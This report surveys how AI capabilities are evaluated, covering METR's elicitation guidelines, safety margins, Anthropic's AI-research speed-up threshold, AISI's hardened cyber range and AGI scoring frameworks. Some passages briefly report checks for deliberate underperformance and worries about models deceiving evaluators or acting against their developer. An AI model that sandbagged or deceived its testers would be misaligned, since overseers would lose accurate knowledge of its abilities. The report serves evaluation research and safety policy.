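METR's 2024 guidelines were an early attempt to turn these concerns into a procedure. The tester improves the agent on practice tasks, runs it on separate test tasks, and reads the record of every failure. The tester then treats each failure according to how easy it would be to fix.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of tokens left. The tester fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. The tester tries to reduce such failures on the practice tasks but counts any that remain in the final score. METR also allowed for trade-offs, where a fix would help on some tasks but hurt on others. For example,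 a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on some tasks, but checking less could cause mistakes on others.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, and 15 of the 60 failures are spurious. If the tester counts those 15 as successes, the score rises from 40% to 55%. METR's rule of thumb was that an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. The tester then declares that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and a second team can check this by trying to find one.

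METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The guidelines' main weakness is that whether a failure looks fixable depends on what people know at the time. METR's examples of real failures included difficulty fitting all the necessary information from a long task into the context window. In 2026, keeping a model's reasoning and compacting its older records raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points. A tester who followed the guidelines in 2024 could have left many such failures in the final score.

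METR now also uses evidence from inside the companies. When evaluating GPT-5, METR (2025) searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading, but that confidence depends on OpenAI having answered accurately.

A low score tends to rule out less when the task needs judgement. People have to read and mark the work, so testers can try far fewer prompts and harnesses than on a task that a program can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added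 much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

### Safety margins and repeat tests

Developers' policies set safety thresholds, levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. Because tests miss some abilities and elicitation methods improve, a careful developer strengthens safeguards while the measured score is still well below the threshold.

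Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of attack tasks, and the model scores 35%. The developer estimates that the test understated the model's ability by 10 points and that better methods will add 2 points a month. That leaves a margin of 15 points, which would be gone in seven and a half months, so the developer should repeat the test well before then.

Repeat testing suits a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. If a new harness makes the model dangerous, the developer can notice and restrict access. Once the developer has published the weights, a repeat test can still reveal the danger, but the developer cannot withdraw the model.

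Margins also depend on milder abilities appearing before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe how this can go wrong. The two may be closer together than the developer expected, so that a model gains both between tests. They may also appear at the same time, for instance when one new elicitation method improves both. And if the concern is that a model will act against its developer, even a test straight after training may be too late, because the model could do harm during training.

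A developer can measure the margin only with a test that the model still fails. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). A developer relying on those benchmarks could not measure the margin for such a model, even if the model were still far from dangerous.

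### How much later methods might add

To choose a margin, a developer has to guess how much future methods will improve an existing model. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the number k for which

score(k × C, without the method) = score(C, with the method)

Suppose a harness raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and the model would have needed five times as much training compute to reach 50% without it. The harness then has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

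A related measure, effective compute, covers the whole difference between an older model and a newer one. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as how much more computing a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model was trained with twice the computing and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has increased fourfold.

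Neither measure gives a reliable margin for a particular danger, because a method can improve performance far more on one task than on another. For example, the harness that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting buffer overflows would do little to improve its medical advice.

METR's 2024 study of gains after initial training found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 improved agents' performance much more than METR's own work on prompts and tools. This suggested that an outside tester could work hard on elicitation and still miss most of the gains the developer would get from the same model a few months later.

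### Whether reinforcement learning has narrowed the gap

Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, especially on tasks that a program can check. By the time GPT-5 came out in 2025, researchers disagreed about whether this training had already brought out most of the models' hidden ability, which some call an elicitation overhang.

Those who think the gap has narrowed argue that training now does much of what testers used to do by hand. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a set of real software faults with only a command line and 74% with a more elaborate harness. They accept that models may still underperform on messy tasks with no clear answer. But a tester can allow for this by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on those tasks as on the checkable ones. They also expect that using far more inference compute might show what models will be able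 to do 6 to 12 months later.

Their opponents reply that companies move on to the next model before anyone has studied the current one thoroughly, and that in three years people will know how to get more out of today's models, even if nobody can yet say how. There is precedent for this, since few people in 2021 would have guessed that "Let's think step by step" could raise a score so much. Developers also put much more effort into programming than into skills such as using a graphical web browser, so poor results there may come from weak elicitation. Another worry is that elicitation methods will gradually stop working as models become more advanced, with no obvious sign of deception.

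The evidence from 2026 supports a different answer for each method. Rewording a clear question now barely changes a reasoning model's score, so reinforcement learning has probably closed most of the gap that prompt wording used to cause. Harnesses still affect scores greatly, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but a tester can avoid much of that gap by running a model as its developer does. Larger token budgets still help on long tasks, and scores in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests were still rising at the largest budget it tried.

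Cybersecurity offers another recent example of a low score that did not last. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap harness closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in alarming results, but its conclusion agrees with findings from AISI and others. On long attacks, a model's failure therefore rules out little unless the tester used a good harness and spent about as much as an attacker would.

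### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under the July 2026 policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. To say it has not met the threshold, Anthropic therefore has to rule out a twofold or greater speed-up.

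In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

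METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's figures, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

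METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

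METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said that those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the published version as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

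The measurements could not have settled the question, because a range from 1.1 to 2.9 includes values above and below two. If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic could have kept saying that nobody had shown one. Because the policy also counts expected progress, Anthropic could act before the evidence was clear, which is the purpose of a safety margin. However, Anthropic decides what it expects, and outsiders would find an expectation even harder to check than a measurement.

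### The UK's hardest cyber range

In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as three separate groups of Windows systems, used for the company's general business, network management and research. The models started with a connection to the network but no password. Their goal was to take control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this goal.

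GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's result puts its success rate on this network above 78% at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, also had 12 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% at the same confidence level, even with exactly the same set-up.

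Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI agents responding to the attack.
- AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
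- A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. The two Astra models' success is therefore strong evidence that they can get through a hardened network on their own, but weaker evidence that they could get through a particular company's network while staff watch for attacks. The easy conditions make Sol's failure more informative, because safeguards and alert defenders cannot explain it. Even so, Sol might succeed with a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance, which AISI says could improve the results.

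The result also shows how quickly a safety margin can disappear. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that saw Sol's score and planned for gains of a few points a month would have badly underestimated the next model.

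OpenAI treated Astra as potentially dangerous before there was any such result. In August, when the model was still unreleased, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety policy. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI's Zero Energy test resembles the second condition more closely, because the models had one goal and had to devise their own attack. It did not test whether they could break into many real systems.

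## How human-level ability across many tasks is measured

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a single kind of skill, whereas a human-level threshold requires a system to match a stated level of human performance across a wide set of cognitive tests. Whether a system meets this threshold depends on which tests the researchers choose, which people they compare it with, and how they combine the results. Two detailed proposals, published in October 2025 and March 2026, borrow heavily from psychology.

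### How psychologists measure many abilities

Psychologists measure intelligence with a battery, a set of short tests of different abilities. People may have to define words, find the missing shape in a pattern, or repeat a list of numbers in reverse order. Everyone gets the same instructions and time limits. The designers first try the battery on a large sample of people, then express each later result as a position in that sample. Someone at the 70th percentile scored higher than 70% of the sample.

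In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and explained this with a single general ability, g. The pattern has held up across many tests and populations, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. To measure it, psychologists look for the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. If every pair among k tests has the same positive correlation r, the share it captures is

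share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 55%. The typical range for people is 40–60%.

This doesn't prove that g is a real thing in the mind. The tests may correlate because they all draw on one mental resource, because each draws on many small skills, some of which other tests also use, or because abilities help one another grow as a person develops.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges abilities in three levels. The top level is g, or general intelligence. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge and processing speed. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering which items went together. The psychologist Kevin McGrew built the model by combining John Carroll's survey of earlier studies with a theory by Raymond Cattell and John Horn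 that separates fluid reasoning from acquired knowledge. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from McGrew's work, including smell, touch and movement.

### The score in *A Definition of AGI*

The first of the two proposals applies the CHC model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI as able and versatile as people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-wrote, defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper uses the CHC model because it rests on a century of test data and because almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow it, openly or not.

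Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten domains, and a total of 100% means AGI. Each domain is worth 10%, which rewards breadth. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure mental ability, not the quality of sensors or limbs. They divide each domain into narrower abilities, each worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind, and one each for planning and for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

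| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images, combining the two |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
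| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, parts of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

GPT-5's scores are very uneven. It gets full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, and that zero accounts for 10 of the 43 points it missed.

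Some of the other gaps are less representative of AI in general. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the definition's authors, reports that GPT-5 invents answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of precise facts without internet access. Anthropic's models at the time invented answers far less often, so they would presumably have lost fewer points for retrieval.

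The definition is a list of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try a system on them, using the best tests available, and judge whether it succeeds. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on the test, but it also leaves room for graders to disagree. An earlier version of the scores put GPT-5 at 58%, and a one-point difference means little.

The 57% score also comes from a single test procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its automatic mode, in which the system sets how much it reasons, so the score may understate what GPT-5 could do at full effort. The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. They say 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested ability, so many graduates would presumably fall short.

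### Why a long context does not count as memory

The storage tasks test whether a system can learn something and remember it later. It might have to recall the plot of a film it was shown last weekend, the name of someone it met yesterday, or a formatting rule it should have followed all week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because their weights stay fixed after training and they start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

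A developer can make up for a model's inability to remember earlier sessions by putting a record of them into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength (here, working memory) to cover a weakness. They object that long contexts take a lot of computation, strain the model's attention, and don't scale to work that builds up over days or weeks. They regard web search in the same way, because it hides the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and can't replace a growing store of private experience. They would accept, for example, a small add-on to the weights that keeps changing as the system learns.

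Their case mixes two arguments. The first is about what counts as part of the mind. A person with a good diary doesn't have a better memory, so a psychologist would take the diary away before testing. The second is a prediction that workarounds will fail as the material grows. A tester can check this by giving a system a month of work and then asking about the first week. If the system answers well from saved notes, it has done the task as written.

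The second argument has weakened since 2025. GPT-5.5 made good use of a game log that could exceed 300,000 lines, far more than it could read at once. But finding a past move in an orderly log is easier than learning a new skill from experience, and notes may never be enough for a model to do the latter. Testers should therefore report memory results with and without external notes.

### Scores for 2026 models

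The 57% is now mainly of historical interest, but no official score has replaced it. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still uses the 2025 figures.

Models have also improved a great deal on other measures. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. These scores can't be converted into an AGI score because the index doesn't score memory, hearing or speed separately.

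Newer models would probably earn some of the points GPT-5 missed. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unstated rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, a task similar to the reasoning task on which GPT-5 scored zero. Vision has improved more slowly, since misread images still caused most of the leading models' errors on Humanity's First Exam. Nobody has systematically tested the other abilities on which GPT-5 lost points. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that Astra had never been tested on several of the abilities they cover.

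In 2025, Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their article, Khoja was more confident in this forecast after seeing newer models, but gave no new scores.

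### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. It draws on neuroscience, cognitive science and intelligence testing. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

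Burnell and colleagues do not treat mathematics as a faculty of its own. Nor do they treat speed as one, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they would measure it separately.

In their procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and a third party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks for each faculty should come in several formats, because people and models can both do unusually well or badly on a particular format. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of those people the system outperformed in each faculty, and report the ten results as a profile.

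Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and users get the whole system anyway. They care about what a system accomplishes, not how, so a memory file that comes with the product could count as memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues would call it a contortion.

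However, a tool can change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues would decide which tools to allow test by test, and give the human participants the same tools as the system.

The framework does not yet appear to have produced a complete profile of a real AI system. The profiles in the paper are of three invented systems, and many of the tests it requires did not exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

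*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), a separate study, comes closest to a real profile. It estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall levels, but the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and tracking objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. The study covers only part of what Google DeepMind proposes and predates the models of autumn 2026.

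### Choosing the people to compare with

A system can score above one human baseline and below another. Suppose it scores 70% on a reasoning test where adults with a secondary education average 60%, graduates 75% and specialists 90%. All three comparisons are accurate, but only the first would support a headline about human-level reasoning.

Many published comparisons measure AI against specialists on narrow tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists areas in which AI passed expert baselines between 2023 and 2026, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with members of the public, but it covers only part of intelligence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that it measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency". Neither kind of comparison shows how a system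 compares with ordinary people across all their abilities.

Burnell and colleagues propose drawing the human baseline from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The sample has to be large because, with 100 people, a system that appears to be at the median could be anywhere from about the 40th to the 60th percentile, and a claim about the 99th percentile would depend on one or two individuals. If participants are bored or rush, the baseline will be too low and the system will look better than it is.

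One of the framework's example profiles is a system above the human median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores follow a normal curve and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the proportion who are above the median on all n faculties is

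1 / (n + 1)

For ten faculties, that is one person in 11. A system could therefore miss this standard and still be more versatile than a typical adult.

### How the combining rule decides the verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, yet their overall score is an average, so high scores in some areas can offset low scores in others. They acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

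Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes the rule. It uses the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent p. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

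A hypothetical system scores 100% in eight domains, 50% in visual processing and 10% in memory storage. Its average is (8 × 100 + 50 + 10) / 10, or 86%. Its harmonic mean is 10 / (8 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.1), or 50%. The table compares it with a second system that scores 70% in every domain.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86% | 70% |
| Geometric mean | 74% | 70% |
| Coherence measure | 72% | 70% |
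| Harmonic mean | 50% | 70% |
| Minimum | 10% | 70% |

If a law set the human-level threshold at 80%, the uneven system would pass under the averaging rule and fail under every other rule. At 60%, it would pass under three rules and fail under two. Whether the even system scores better than the uneven one also depends on the rule.

The effect on real scores is just as large. Using the earlier version of GPT-5's scores, Fourati calculates an average of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of practically zero. On the coherence measure, GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

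GPT-5's 24% on the coherence measure depends mostly on one domain, memory storage, where the model scores 0%. In Fourati's example, raising that score to 30% with no other improvement would increase the average from 58% to 61% and the coherence measure to about 55%.

GPT-5's coherence score also depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise the score by 12 points, to about 36%. Few graders could tell a memory score of one millionth from one of 1%, so that difference is hard to justify.

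The geometric mean also depends on how the designers divide abilities into domains. If they had treated storage and retrieval as one memory domain, GPT-5 would have scored 20% in it, and its geometric mean would have been about 55% instead of 16%. Splitting domains further lowers the mean because it exposes more zeros. When Fourati applied an unweighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score in that domain fell from 70% to 5%.

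Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles solved is not on the same scale as a percentage of human ability.

The average is the better rule for tracking progress, because the minimum would stay at zero until memory improved, whatever else a model learned. But the average is a poor rule for deciding whether a system has reached human level, because a system that fails a whole kind of task doesn't match human versatility, however good it is at mathematics. For that decision, requiring a certain level in each domain fits the definition better, as long as most people reach that level.

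### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists have validated their test batteries on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this validation does not carry over to AI. A standard procedure lets different testers repeat a test on an AI system, but it doesn't show that the questions measure the same ability in AI as in people.

The technical requirement is measurement invariance. A test has it if two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

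P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, seems to be an exception to this rule. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models in 2025 did worse than most people on the original pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when the same problems were described in text. The test measures reasoning in people with normal sight, but much of what it measured in those models was vision, so some of the points GPT-5 lost for reasoning may belong under visual processing.

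Tests designed for people also rely on correlations between abilities. Someone who can repeat an unusually long list of digits is probably above average at reasoning as well, so a short test supports a broad conclusion. A language model can copy thousands of digits from its context window, but this is little evidence of its other abilities.

Benchmark scores correlate more strongly across models than test scores do across people, but this could be a result of how models are developed. Krakauer treated each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one component captured 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in people. The models are not a random sample, because each new one is meant to improve on the last, they learn from overlapping text, and developers aim at well-known benchmarks. If old models are bad at everything and new ones are good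 at everything, the scores will correlate whether or not the models have anything like g, the general factor in human intelligence.

The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. These figures come from only eight and four models respectively, so they are weak evidence. If the trend is real, good results in one domain will become less predictive of results in others, and testers will have to measure each ability directly.

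A more practical check is whether a score predicts what a system does elsewhere. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests made for people. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism it ran in the opposite direction. Those tests concern attitudes, and a model may simply give the approved answer, so the result only suggests that tests of ability might have a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues accept that the link between their ten faculties and real work still needs evidence. They expect a system that is weak at planning to struggle with long tasks, but researchers have not established how weak it can be before the work suffers.

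## How a human-level threshold could be crossed unnoticed

No current AI system has a published score for all the abilities listed by either Hendrycks and colleagues or Burnell and colleagues. If a system had reached human level across all of them in 2026, there would be no result to show it. The argument that a crossing could go unnoticed has three steps:

1. Whether a system meets a human-level threshold depends on what it can do, not on whether anyone has tested it.
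2. People will recognise that it meets the threshold only if someone tests the right system, gets it to show what it can do, compares it with a suitable group of people, applies an agreed rule, and makes the result known.
3. Any of these can go wrong without changing what the system can do.

So a system could cross the threshold without anyone recognising it, though this argument is not evidence that one has. Critics can challenge the first step by denying that there is a definite line to cross, or the second by pointing to other ways of noticing, such as effects on the economy. The third step is the easiest to support because there are real examples of most of these failures.

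### Testing the wrong system

Developers often have stronger models than the ones outsiders can test. GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, but OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. In the meantime, the public got ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes the wait in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying staff were sure from their first conversations with GPT-4 that it would change the world.

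The same gap existed in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's account, as relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than the newly released GPT-6 Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Tests of Astra that month therefore did not measure the capabilities of OpenAI's best model.

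Tests of released models can also come late. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. If a model released during that year had reached 100%, their published scores would not have shown it.

Governments do not fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that nobody had to approve Astra before its release. Under an American executive order from June, developers may voluntarily give government agencies up to 30 days' access before a broad release. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Official reviews also tend to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, so even a thorough one might not compare a model's memory or attention with people's.

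### First example: a harness that restores memory

Suppose a law sets the human-level threshold at the 50th percentile of adults in each of ten faculties. A system scores at the 70th percentile in nine of them. It reaches only the 30th in memory, because the tester's harness discards its earlier reasoning. A second tester runs the same weights in a harness that keeps the reasoning, and its memory score rises to the 58th percentile.

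| Harness | Memory | Each of the other nine | Average of ten | Above the median in all ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards earlier reasoning | 30 | 70 | 66 | No |
| Keeps earlier reasoning | 58 | 70 | 69 | Yes |

The average hardly changes, but the legal verdict does. If the developer finished training the system in January and the second test took place in September, it is also unclear when the system crossed the line. If the memory feature already existed in January, the system could have passed then, and nobody noticed for eight months. If engineers invented the feature in July, the system could not have passed before then. Hendrycks and colleagues might say that the system never crossed the line, because they think stored records cover up a missing ability.

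A change of this size is realistic, since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when its harness handled memory differently. *AGI is Here*, an online essay from February 2026, goes further, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were already a "minimum viable AGI", that their remaining limitations were mostly due to their harnesses, and that AGI perhaps should have been declared with earlier models. However, the essay's example of a missing ability is making a peanut butter sandwich, which also requires a robot, and better memory would do little for a model that misreads images.

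### Baselines and graders that hide a crossing

If the human baseline is demanding, a system can outperform ordinary people and still appear to fall short of human level. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so a score of 60% would seem far below human level, even though it is higher than the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester.

People also grade much of the work in other tests, and they may not recognise answers that are better than their own. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* illustrates this with chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have started ranking programs by grading their moves, and this would have worked well for decades. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters chose were not always the ones that won. Researchers can still measure chess programs by having them play one another, but most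 kinds of work have no such contest.

Better-than-human performance is harder to recognise in medicine. Suppose doctors have found 100 cancers in a set of 1,000 scans. One model flags exactly those 100. A better model flags the same 100 and another 20 that are real but that no doctor can see. A grader using the doctors' answers will count 20 false alarms and give the better model the lower score. Following up the 20 patients would reveal the mistake, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. With treatments, there may be nothing to follow up. If a model recommends an unusual drug and the doctors reject it, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

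Manheim's argument is mainly about systems far better than the best people. It matters less for a threshold at the human median, because an expert can usually recognise work as good as an average adult's. But it could still matter if a system must pass in every faculty, because a system that failed one faculty by giving answers too good for graders to recognise would fail the whole test.

### Second example: small errors in ten measurements

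A fair test with a clear rule can still miss a crossing by chance. Suppose a system is truly at the 55th percentile of humans in all ten faculties, and the rule requires it to score above the human median in each. The testers' estimate for each faculty has a standard error of 5 percentile points, about what they would get by comparing the system with 100 people.

The system will seem to be at or below the median in a faculty if the estimate is too low by 5 points or more, which is one standard error. With normally distributed errors, this happens about 16% of the time, so the system passes a single faculty about 84% of the time. If the errors in the ten faculties are independent, the chance of passing all ten is

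0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The test will therefore miss the crossing about 82% of the time. This rate depends heavily on the rule and the sample size.

| Test of the same system | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| Estimate above the median in all ten, 100 people | 18% |
| Estimate above the median in all ten, 400 people | 79% |
| Average of the ten estimates above the median, 100 people | More than 99% |
| 95% confidence of being above the median in each of the ten, 100 people | About 1 in 700,000 |

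A cautious scientist might choose the rule in the last row, and would then almost never recognise this system. A system well above the median in every faculty would be much easier to recognise. One at the 65th percentile in each faculty would pass the first test about 99% of the time.

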